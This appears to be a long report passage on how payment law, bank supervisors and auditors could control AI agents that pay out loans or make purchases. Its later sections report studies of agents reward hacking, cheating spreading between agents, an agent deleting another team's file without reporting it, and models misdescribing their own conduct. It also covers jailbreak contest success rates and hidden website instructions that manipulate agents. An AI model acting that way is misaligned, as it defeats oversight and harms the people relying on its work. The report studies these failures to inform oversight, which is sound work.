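The regulation has a partial answer for uncertain amounts. When a card payer agrees to have a sum blocked, as a hotel might require, the code can be specific to that sum. One code can also cover a batch of payments, but it must be tied to the total amount and the specified payees. Neither provision covers an unknown payee. Authenticating the mandate once therefore doesn't seem to satisfy the rule, unless the customer names the shop. The customer has other options:

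| Route | What the customer authenticates | Whether it suits the printer mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the purchase | The exact amount and shop | Yes, but the customer has to be available |
| Trusted payees | Adding a shop to a list at the bank | Only for shops already on the list |
| Recurring payments | The first payment in a series | No, because the amount and payee must stay the same |
| Low-value payments | Nothing | No, because 120 euros is over the 30-euro limit |
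| Transaction risk analysis | Nothing | Possibly, if the provider's fraud rate is low enough |

The exemption for trusted payees has no maximum amount, so an agent could use it to spend 120 or 1,200 euros at a listed shop. The bank may still require authentication, as it can for any exempt payment. The exemption for recurring payments suits an agent that pays the same loan instalment every month. Risk analysis may work poorly at first, because an agent running on a distant server could look like an unfamiliar device in an abnormal location.

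If a customer gave the agent a password and control of the phone that approves payments, anyone who took over the agent would have both elements, which defeats the purpose of keeping them independent. The provider is also supposed to protect the elements against disclosure and unauthorised use.

Lawyers agree more on the problem than on how to solve it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, considers the authentication rules poorly suited to agents that make several payments for a consumer. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* discusses stored payment credentials, the trusted-payee exemption and authenticating the customer when the agent is set up, but leaves open whether these are enough. Companies may have an easier route, because their providers can skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the supervisor is satisfied that these are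 at least as secure. This exemption might cover an agent that pays suppliers.

The payments industry is trying to make mandates verifiable. One scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, includes a signed "Intent Mandate", according to the anonymous online guide *Introduction and Taxonomy*. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the customer's instructions. If the customer signed a limit of 150 euros, an agent couldn't raise it to 1,500 without invalidating the signature.

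A signature doesn't ensure that the agent follows the instructions. Pinsent Masons separates the validity of the original mandate from whether each later payment stays within it. Software can check the price and the date, but deciding whether a printer is "suitable" requires judgement. The software also has to keep a running total, because two printers at 120 euros each are individually under the limit but cost 240 euros together. The bank should make these checks itself. If only the agent makes them, the customer is relying on what Kaptein and colleagues call voluntary compliance.

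### Who bears the loss

The law firm Ashurst explains that under the current EU directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the customer authorised the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. In the UK, providers must refund unauthorised payments unless they can prove gross negligence or intentional deception, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that this system was designed around human behaviour.

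If the agent buys a poor printer for 120 euros, the customer probably bears the loss unless they have a right to return it. The payment was within the mandate, and an unwise purchase isn't fraud. Such purchases don't count towards the provider's fraud rate, so that rate could be excellent even if agents regularly bought the wrong things.

If a thief steals the agent's credentials and spends 1,200 euros, the payment is unauthorised and the customer has a strong claim to a refund. The outcome is less clear if the agent itself spends 1,200 euros despite the 150-euro limit. The customer never consented to that amount, but may have given the agent valid credentials. In May 2026 the law firm Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds the customer's limit.

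The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would make such disputes somewhat easier for customers. Under the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), a record of strong authentication would not necessarily prove that the customer authorised a payment. The recitals also call for providers to refund unauthorised payments immediately, or to investigate for up to 15 business days if they have objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The customer would usually pay at most 50 euros of the loss.

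The text also covers customers whom fraudsters manipulate into paying. It extends refunds beyond unauthorised payments, but not to every fraud, because that would be costly and might make customers less careful. Customers can get a refund, for example, when a fraudster impersonates their bank. Cases where a fake shop deceives an agent with hidden instructions on its website are harder to classify, because the fraudster has manipulated the agent, not the customer.

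### The changes under way in the EU and the UK

The new EU regulation isn't law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to complete its second reading. Before that vote, the consultants Sartor and Orban projected in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* that firms would have to comply from the first half of 2028. The law firm Arthur Cox expects clearer rules on when authentication applies, including for payments that a merchant initiates. Until the new regulation takes effect, the 2018 rules and their fraud rates continue to apply.

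The EBA doesn't appear to have issued a position on payments by agents. However, the payments company Stripe raised authentication, fraud and liability with EU officials at a February meeting of national innovation offices, according to ESMA's *EFIF SoCs meeting February 2026* (2026).

The UK is considering a larger change. The Treasury said in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026) that strong authentication had reduced fraud but caused burdensome friction. The government has committed to start revoking the authentication regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write "more outcomes-based rules". It has also asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agents. A separate proposal would let payment firms lodge a mandate for a series of payments with a customer's bank, which could give standing mandates a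 clearer legal basis.

If the FCA takes "outcomes-based" to mean a maximum fraud rate, with a fixed formula and an audit, providers will have a result to achieve. If it only asks for authentication appropriate to the risk, the requirement will be closer to a management-based one, and two banks could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

The FCA plans a framework covering AI agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). For now, it has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities would follow (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). A bank that refuses these payments will need a way to recognise them, which may be difficult if the agent uses the customer's own credentials.

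## How bank supervisors treat models and agents

Bank supervisors rarely set numerical limits, like the maximum fraud rate in EU payment law, for the models a bank uses to decide who gets a loan. They look at how the bank builds and checks its models, and at who is responsible for them. In April 2026 the US banking agencies rewrote their guidance on models and left AI agents out of it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its existing rules to agents and holds senior managers accountable.

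### How a bank checks a model

For 15 years the main US text on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk is the danger that a wrong or misused model leads to losses or bad decisions. Supervisors expected banks to validate their models, have independent people challenge them, compare their output with what later happened, and review each one at least once a year.

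SR 11-7 did not mention language models, but its questions were general enough to apply to them. In *Agent Risk Management*, the blogger quintona describes SR 11-7 as the kind of framework bank examiners would instinctively use for a generative AI system.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7 but kept its main ideas. Validation still has three parts. For the lending agent's credit score, the bank would first check whether the design makes sense, including the data and assumptions. It would then compare the score's predictions with what borrowers did. Finally, it would keep monitoring the score as customers, products and the economy change.

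The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the score predicts that 40 of 1,000 borrowers will default, and 65 do. If the defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about six, so chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 25. But a recession makes many borrowers default together, so the gap may not come from a flaw in the score. Under the guidance, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model when results stay outside performance thresholds that the bank itself sets.

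The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. They need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and standing in the organisation. For example, validators are not independent enough if their bonuses depend on the number of loans made, and they lack standing if the head of lending can ignore them.

Parts of the new text are looser than the old one. It no longer calls for a yearly review of every model, and the agencies now say the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, with controls such as limits on its use. Those limits are about the closest the guidance comes to the lending agent's payment cap, and they are only an example of what a bank might do.

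### Why the agent and the cap are both outside the US guidance

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The lending agent therefore splits into three parts:

| Part of the lending agent | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
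|---|---|
| A conventional statistical credit score | Yes |
| The language model that chats, reads documents and chooses tools | No |
| The payment cap of 5,000 euros | No |

This division is awkward in practice. Suppose the language model reads a payslip and records a monthly income of 3,400 euros instead of 2,400. The score is then based on the wrong income, even if the scoring method is sound. The guidance treats input quality as part of a model's risk, so a careful validator of the score would still have to test how well the language model reads payslips.

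Even for the credit score, the guidance doesn't set enforceable standards, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that this becomes an unsafe or unsound practice, but a departure from the guidance is not itself grounds for action.

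The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that, despite the exclusion, agents remain subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. The guidance leaves each bank to determine, through its own governance, suitable controls for anything outside the guidance's scope. An American examiner can therefore ask why the lending agent has no payment cap, but the model guidance has no passage on agents for the examiner to cite.

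The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. US banks now have more official advice about conventional scorecards than about agents that can pay out loans. The agencies' decision to wait is defensible, since a detailed text might have been out of date within months.

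### The UK holds a named person responsible

The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI. *Our approach to Agentic AI*, its statement of 24 November 2026, explains what it expects, under existing rules, of firms that use agents. According to Albu, responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls they need to manage those risks in real time and under stress.

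The words "in real time" matter for the lending agent's payouts because a monthly report on wrong payments wouldn't show that the bank can control an agent that makes 68 payouts an hour. A limit applied before each payment would show this, though the FCA doesn't appear to prescribe one.

Stress can also make a bank's software flag more payouts than employees can check. Suppose the software normally sends them 2% of payouts, little more than one an hour, and they spend 20 minutes on each. If a wave of forged payslips makes the software flag half of all payouts, the bank has 34 cases an hour and needs more than 11 people working at once. The bank should decide beforehand whether customers whose payouts can't be checked in time must wait or the agent pays them unchecked, and test that the software does what it decided.

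Supervisors rely mainly on two existing sets of rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for particular areas of a firm and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in those areas.

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires a bank to decide what a good outcome is for a loan applicant, monitor whether customers get it, and put problems right. The FCA calls its approach outcome-focused, but the duty is closer to a management duty than an outcome-level requirement because it sets no measurable result, such as a maximum rate of wrongful rejections. It can still lead to enforcement. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) identifies this risk where AI used in credit unfairly disadvantages some groups, or where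 a firm can't explain its results to customers or supervisors.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of UK banks, has a statement on model risk, SS1/23. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite", in contrast with the American text. SS1/23 also defines models more broadly than the American text does, because it includes those with qualitative output. A language model that sorts applicants into "affordable" and "unaffordable" could therefore count. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that aren't models but materially affect business decisions. A gate with 200 interacting lending rules might be complex enough, though a single payment cap probably isn't.

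### What the FCA's examples add

Firms had asked how these general rules apply to new uses of AI, and Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. The FCA drew these examples from its supervision, its contact with industry, and tests in its AI Lab.

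LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (the ability to keep services going when something fails). The firm advises banks to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove how they meet the FCA's expectations.

*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's concern about one poor practice, depending too heavily on outside suppliers. If the company that provides the lending agent's language model had an outage, a bank without an alternative might be unable to process loans. The bank could keep a second model ready or have employees take over, but neither would guarantee normal service, because the second model may judge applicants differently and there may be too few employees.

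Such examples help a bank compare itself with others, but they don't show how much is enough. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Lawyers still expect enforcement. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports their warning that the FCA has found failings at more than 200 firms.

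The FCA has come closer to recommending specific controls where consumers use their own agents. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that its advice to the public includes approving each transaction or letting an agent act within predetermined limits. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) also reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits. But advice to customers doesn't oblige a bank to offer or enforce a spending limit, and it doesn't cover the bank's own lending agent.

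In September the FCA had published observations from firms on "harness engineering", the controls and processes around a model that make its output useful, safe and reliable. The payment gate is part of such a harness. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes that this publication, which is mainly about cyber security, creates no new rules, guidance or expectations.

### Where accountability comes under strain

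*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board and published in July, examines how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. It finds the overall framework sound but shows where supervisors may have trouble applying it as people hand more decisions to AI.

The review describes five roles for the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator works alongside it. A consultant receives the AI's recommendations and decides, although the name suggests that the human gives the advice. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An observer only monitors an AI that acts by itself within set limits.

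One bank can have several of these arrangements at once. A loan officer who reads the credit score and decides is in the consultant role. When the gate sends a payout to an employee, that employee is an approver. For the other payouts up to 5,000 euros, the bank's staff are observers.

Mills judges that the Senior Managers Regime works well in the first three roles. When the person is an approver, accountability remains clear but the process becomes harder to oversee. When the person is an observer, the regime reaches what the review calls a pressure point, because the firm may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. The Consumer Duty raises a similar problem, because a customer's one-time consent to let an AI act may mean little after thousands of small decisions.

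If the agent pays out 50,000 euros instead of 5,000 and the bank never installed a cap, the executive responsible for lending will have trouble arguing that they took reasonable steps, because the danger was obvious and a cap would have been cheap. It is much less clear what the executive should have done about an agent whose approvals drifted over six months while each decision looked normal. They might have ordered monthly comparisons between districts or repeated last winter's tests, but the law doesn't specify either. Mills reports that firms want clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

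The threat of personal sanctions gives an executive a stronger reason to ask for a missing control than a fine on the firm does, because the firm can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. But this works only if the executive knows enough about the agent to notice that a control is missing, and the threat doesn't itself stop the agent from making a payment.

The Mills Review proposes that the FCA use AI agents in its own work, but Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* notes that they would go no further than the consultant and approver levels of autonomy. Human supervisors would keep responsibility for key decisions.

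### Doubts about a human in the loop

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned whether AI should be governed by putting a "human in the loop", an employee who stands in front of each decision. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

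The lending agent shows why they may be right. An employee who checks every payout will see almost only good loans, and after a few hundred correct approvals may be tempted to stop reading. The bank will still have a record of human approval for every loan, including the bad ones. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the same weakness if a bank treats the presence of an overseer as proof of oversight.

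Human approval may still help if it is required only for selected payouts. Suppose 600 of the agent's 600,000 yearly payouts are bad. Reviewing every payout for three minutes takes 30,000 hours and might catch a quarter of the bad ones, or 150. Suppose instead that software flags the most suspicious 2%, which include 360 of the bad payouts. If employees spend 20 minutes on each flagged payout and catch 80% of the bad ones, they stop 288 in 4,000 hours.

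These rates are invented, and the result depends on them. The other 240 bad payouts never reach a person, because selective review can catch only the errors its trigger flags. If a written rule triggers review, for example whenever an account number has changed, the bank can test that every matching case goes to an employee. But no employee will review the cases where the agent is confidently wrong if the agent decides when to ask for help.

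The officials' alternative is also incomplete, because overall accountability gives the bank a reason to control the agent but the bank still needs a way to do it. The cap can control the payout, which leaves employees free for cases that need judgement. For wrongful rejections, reviewing a random sample of decisions may be more useful than approving each one, because it also shows how often the agent makes mistakes.

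### More specific rules in the EU and guidance in Singapore

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more prescriptive than the American guidance or the FCA's general duties. It has been binding on banks and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It concerns the security and reliability of their technology in general, so it covers the systems an agent runs on without treating agents as a separate category.

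DORA combines a duty to manage technology risk with several required mechanisms. A bank must limit access to its systems to what legitimate and approved functions need. It must record, test, assess and approve changes to those systems. At least once a year it must test all systems that support critical or important functions. Larger institutions that their supervisors select must also undergo simulated attacks at least every three years. A bank must send the authorities its first report on a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

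A supplementary regulation requires the bank to review access rights at least every six months for systems supporting critical or important functions. If an engineer gives the lending agent a refund tool in January for a short trial and forgets to remove it, the review should find this by July. The duty is quite specific, but the agent could misuse the tool for up to six months before anyone had to check.

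DORA also governs contracts with technology suppliers. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank the right to monitor the supplier, including through access and audits. This could help a bank whose agent depends on another company's language model, though inspecting that company's security wouldn't show whether the model treats loan applicants fairly.

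None of this requires a payment cap. Under DORA, the bank must restrict which systems the agent can reach, and arguably what it can do there, but the bank decides which functions to approve. If the bank has approved payments of any size, the agent stays within its access rights when it sends 50,000 euros.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines specifically on AI risk management. It took comments until 31 January 2026, so the final wording may differ. The proposal covers generative AI and agents, which the American agencies left out. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how far the bank relies on it. The lending agent would probably rate highly on all three.

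The bank would then apply controls in proportion to that rating, covering areas such as data, fairness, human oversight, testing, monitoring and changes. MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. The proposal specifies what a bank should consider in more detail than the FCA's general rules do, but leaves the bank to choose most of the controls. DORA, by contrast, imposes firm duties on access and testing but contains little about whether an AI model makes good decisions.

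### What a supervisor would request

Apart from DORA's mechanisms, these texts mainly require a process or a responsible person. None of them caps the lending agent's payout or sets a maximum rate of wrongful rejections. The bank usually decides how much failure is acceptable, and the supervisor judges whether that decision was reasonable.

The supervisor therefore depends heavily on evidence that the bank produces. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on cyber resilience from the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), gives a useful idea of what to look for, although it is explicitly not a statement of policy or supervisory requirements. It concentrates on the deployed system rather than the model, including what an agent can access, what authority it has, and which critical operations it can affect.

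| Evidence for the lending agent | Text that supports the request |
|---|---|
| Predicted and actual defaults for each score band, with the validator's objections and the bank's response | The Federal Reserve's guidance, for the score only |
| The name of the responsible executive and a record of the steps they took | The Senior Managers Regime |
| A list of the actions the agent may take alone, and tests of its controls under normal and extreme conditions | The FCA's November statement |
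| Current access rights, the date of the last review, and the approval for each change to the gate | DORA |
| The agent's entry in the AI inventory and the reasons for its risk rating | The MAS proposal |
| A comparison of completed payouts with signed loan agreements | The DFSA's paper, as a matter for discussion |

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. A record that an executive discussed the agent at 12 meetings shows attention, but not whether the agent works. A test in which the gate refuses a request for 5,001 euros shows that the limit worked on that request. Comparing predicted with actual defaults shows how well the score performed, but only for people who received loans.

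The comparison of payouts with loan agreements would be especially useful after a failure. If the payment system crashes while the agent is making 40 payouts, the bank needs to know which customers already have their money before it lets the agent try again. Otherwise, it may pay some customers twice. The DFSA's paper distinguishes restoring a service from "trusted recovery", in which the firm can also rely on its identities, data and transaction records.

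The Dubai paper also raises the question of whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. Wrongly approving a loan below the cap is a permitted action, so the access records will look in order. To find such loans, the supervisor would have to read the payslips in a sample of applications, or wait several months to see who repays.

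## What an auditor can verify

Supervisors rely on evidence the bank itself produces, so somebody independent has to check it. Accountants probably have the most developed method for this. Auditors of US-listed companies follow *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing the controls behind a company's financial statements. An auditor could apply it to the lending agent's payment cap with few changes, although it doesn't mention AI agents. Wrongful rejections are harder to audit because the auditor has to estimate how often they happen.

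### Design and operation

An auditor who follows AS 2201 tests a control's design separately from its operation. A control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or detect important errors when people operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it works as designed in practice and the people who perform it have the necessary authority and competence.

Auditors often test the design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the company's accounts and question staff at each important step. For the lending agent, an auditor might follow a single loan of 4,800 euros from the application to the bank's ledger. This could reveal that a program after the gate can repeat a transfer. A gap of this kind cost Knight Capital over $460 million.

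To test how the control operates, the auditor can ask staff about it, watch it work, read the documents it produces, or perform it again independently. The PCAOB lists these methods from the least to the most evidence they ordinarily give, and doesn't accept asking alone as sufficient. For the payment cap, the auditor would perform the control again by sending the gate a request for 5,001 euros, as an assessor under NIST's SP 800-53A might also do.

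AS 2201 requires the auditor to test the payout cap directly, even if the accounts contain no errors, because a year without an excessive payout may only mean that the agent never requested one. A missing cap counts as a deficiency even if it has caused no loss.

An audit provides "reasonable assurance", not certainty, and an auditor can judge a control effective even if it occasionally fails. That tolerance makes sense for financial statements, where small errors don't matter much, but it fits poorly with a rule that forbids every payout above 5,000 euros. A single payout of 50,000 euros would break the rule, even if the auditor still judged the control effective.

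The auditor's opinion under AS 2201 concerns the controls on one date, usually the end of the financial year, although the evidence has to cover a sufficient period. A supervisor who wants to know whether the cap worked every day of the year should therefore ask for a conclusion about the whole year.

### Why one test can be enough for software

Suppose the bank has no gate, and employees must approve each payout instead. They may check some payouts carefully and skip others. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that employees skip no more than 5% of the checks needs a random sample of 59 payouts with no skipped checks, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, the auditor needs about 300 payouts with no skipped checks.

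A program that compares the amount with a limit of 5,000 euros applies the same rule every time. Once the auditor has tested amounts below, at and above the limit, repeating those tests adds almost no evidence. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for accountants, calls this the "test of one". In practice the auditor needs one test for each kind of case that the program treats differently.

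Under AS 2201, an auditor can carry over last year's test of an automated control, a strategy called benchmarking. The auditor must verify that the control hasn't changed and must keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations. After the first test of an automated cap, the auditor's work is therefore mainly to find out who can alter it.

A control can also start behaving differently without any change to its code. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, so errors in the table make the interest wrong. The bank probably keeps the figure of 5,000 in a settings file, so the auditor has to check that file as well. The PCAOB also describes a control that assumes all amounts are positive and stops working when negative amounts appear.

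An auditor can't rely on a single test (a "test of one") of a learned filter, even if the bank stops updating it, because the filter's decision on one message doesn't show how it will treat a different wording.

### What the auditor still has to show

A successful test of the gate leaves four things to establish about the lending agent.

An auditor can verify that a rule is correct by comparing its code with what the bank or the law requires. This comparison can reveal design errors. For example, a 5,000-euro cap that ignores currency would let through a payment of 5,000 pounds, which is worth more. A rule that requires an identity check before payment may allow the payment even if the customer failed the check.

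**Every payment passes through the gate.** The auditor can match each transfer in the payment system with an approval in the gate's log. If the agent made 50,012 payouts in a month and the log contains 50,000 approvals, 12 payments either bypassed the gate or lost their log entries. Software can match all the payments, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. Matching can't reveal a path around the gate that nobody has used yet, so the auditor also needs a list of every program and person with credentials for the payment system.

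An auditor can check whether the configuration changed during the year. If an engineer raises the cap to 50,000 euros one afternoon in March and lowers it again that evening, a test in December won't reveal it. The auditor could find the change in the records of changes, or in the log entries if each one includes a fingerprint of the rules in force. Because the gate is deterministic, the auditor can also run the whole year's requests through the approved version and compare the results with the original decisions. Any difference needs an explanation. This comparison works only if the bank has kept the inputs, including the customer records that the gate used.

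**The logs are complete.** An auditor can detect refusals missing from the log by looking for gaps in the consecutive entry numbers or by comparing the log with a separate record of the agent's tool calls. Matching payments with approvals can't reveal them, because a refused request never becomes a payment. Missing refusals matter because a sudden rise in excessive requests may be the first sign that the agent has gone wrong.

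If all four hold, the auditor can give a conclusion about all 600,000 payouts in a year. The remaining doubt is about people and records rather than the language model's future behavior, because managers can override controls and employees can collude to get around them.

### What a clean test record proves

Nobody can read a language model's code to see which applicants it will wrongly reject. The auditor has to run cases and count failures. If the agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

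(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million actions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 30,000 clean trials, the auditor still can't rule out 100 failures a month at that volume. That figure is an upper bound, and the true rate could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a month, the auditor would need three million clean trials.

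A bank can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many cases it needs to support an accuracy threshold it has set under the EU AI Act. If the threshold is 1% wrongful rejections, 300 qualified applicants are enough, provided that the agent accepts them all. But a good agent would usually fail this test. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would accept all 300 only 22% of the time. A larger test makes it easier to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. With 2,000 cases, the bank can allow 12 failures and still support the 1% limit, and the same agent would pass about four times in five.

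Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each step is 99.9% reliable and steps fail independently, a 50-step task has about a 95% chance (0.999^50) of finishing without a failure. For the whole task to be 99.9% reliable, each step could fail at most about once in 50,000 times, and showing this would take about 150,000 test steps without a failure. This calculation overstates the risk of failure if the agent corrects some of its mistakes, so it may be better to test whole loan applications.

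When a model fails some of the sampled tests, an auditor can estimate a range for its true pass rate. For 900 passes in 1,000, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. A model that scores exactly 90% on China's test of answers may therefore have a true rate below the pass mark. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 90% would have to require around 916 passes.

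### When the arithmetic stops applying

These bounds hold only if the trials resemble actual use. Suppose the agent reads typed payslips perfectly but misreads 5% of photographed ones. The bank tests it on 3,000 applications, of which 30 contain photographs. The agent has about a 21% chance of making no mistakes, which would give an upper bound of 0.1%. If 40% of real customers then send photographs, the agent will misread 2% of payslips, 20 times the bound.

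The model may also change after an auditor tests it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of an OpenAI model's biological safeguards. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions and had a week to assess them before its final report. An early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in one test, and its replacement refused them all. This was an improvement, but the earlier results on that test no longer described the model OpenAI was about to release. A bank has the same problem when its supplier updates the lending agent's model, and 30,000 clean trials of the old version may establish very little about the new one.

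Attackers choose their attempts deliberately. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests in which people try to get models past their safeguards. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in a November 2026 contest, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Skill also mattered, since only 1,179 of the contestants broke any model. Someone who finds a phrase that works can reuse it immediately, so the average rate no longer predicts their chance of success.

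The payment cap, by contrast, blocks every request for 50,000 euros, however often the attacker tries and however the request is worded. To get around it, an attacker has to find a flaw in the rule or a way to bypass the gate, and an auditor can look for both.

Agents can fail to act independently even without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents on whether cheating spreads between them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejection by an AI reviewer gave limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated after a teammate's attempt had been rejected.

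If the bank's agents share notes, their failures could cluster. Suppose 100 teams of agents complete 30,000 actions in total without a failure. If agents in the same team tend to fail together, those actions may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3% instead of 0.01%.

### How often agents cheat in tests

Measured rates of reward hacking, in which an agent takes an improper shortcut to complete a task, differ greatly between models. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a reward hacking test that ran each of 20 models through 25 scenarios across 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting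 it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A bank would therefore need a good reason to build its agent on either of the last two.

The scores are less useful for setting a limit on failures. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. Gray Swan averages over the scenarios, so a score of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The scores also don't give a failure rate for loan applications. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself. It keeps the test items private, which should make it harder for developers to train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

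The figures also depend on the method of detection. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model to search for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions. It calls its results lower bounds because the model may miss cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its own tool, although people reviewed each instance of successful cheating that it reported.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a new audit in which 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, and contrasts this with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of records from a cybersecurity test. The two percentages have different denominators and probably cover different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much NIST missed. But a low count can result from a weak search, so it doesn't by itself show that agents rarely cheat. Kouremetis also tested prompts that forbade cheating. The strictest one reduced the rate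 from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still got some passes by cheating, and four models cheated more with the prompt than without it.

An auditor can't settle the matter by asking the agent. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the institute asked five models about their conduct afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Accountants don't accept an employee's word as sufficient evidence about a control, and an agent's word seems to deserve no more weight.

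### How context changes whether an agent follows a rule

A bank might respond by testing its agent on the exact rule that matters. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) shows how much the result of such a test can depend on what else the agent reads. In the study, 12 language models acted as purchasing assistants in a simulated company, and each chose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation in the prompt covered purchases above $1,000 and concerned suppliers with an environmental certificate. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, while three suppliers without the certificate charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered faster.

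The experiment tested each model 25 times on every combination of three wordings of the regulation and four levels of enforcement. The wording was a command, a neutral statement or a statement that compliance was optional. Enforcement ranged from no mention of a fine to a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models.

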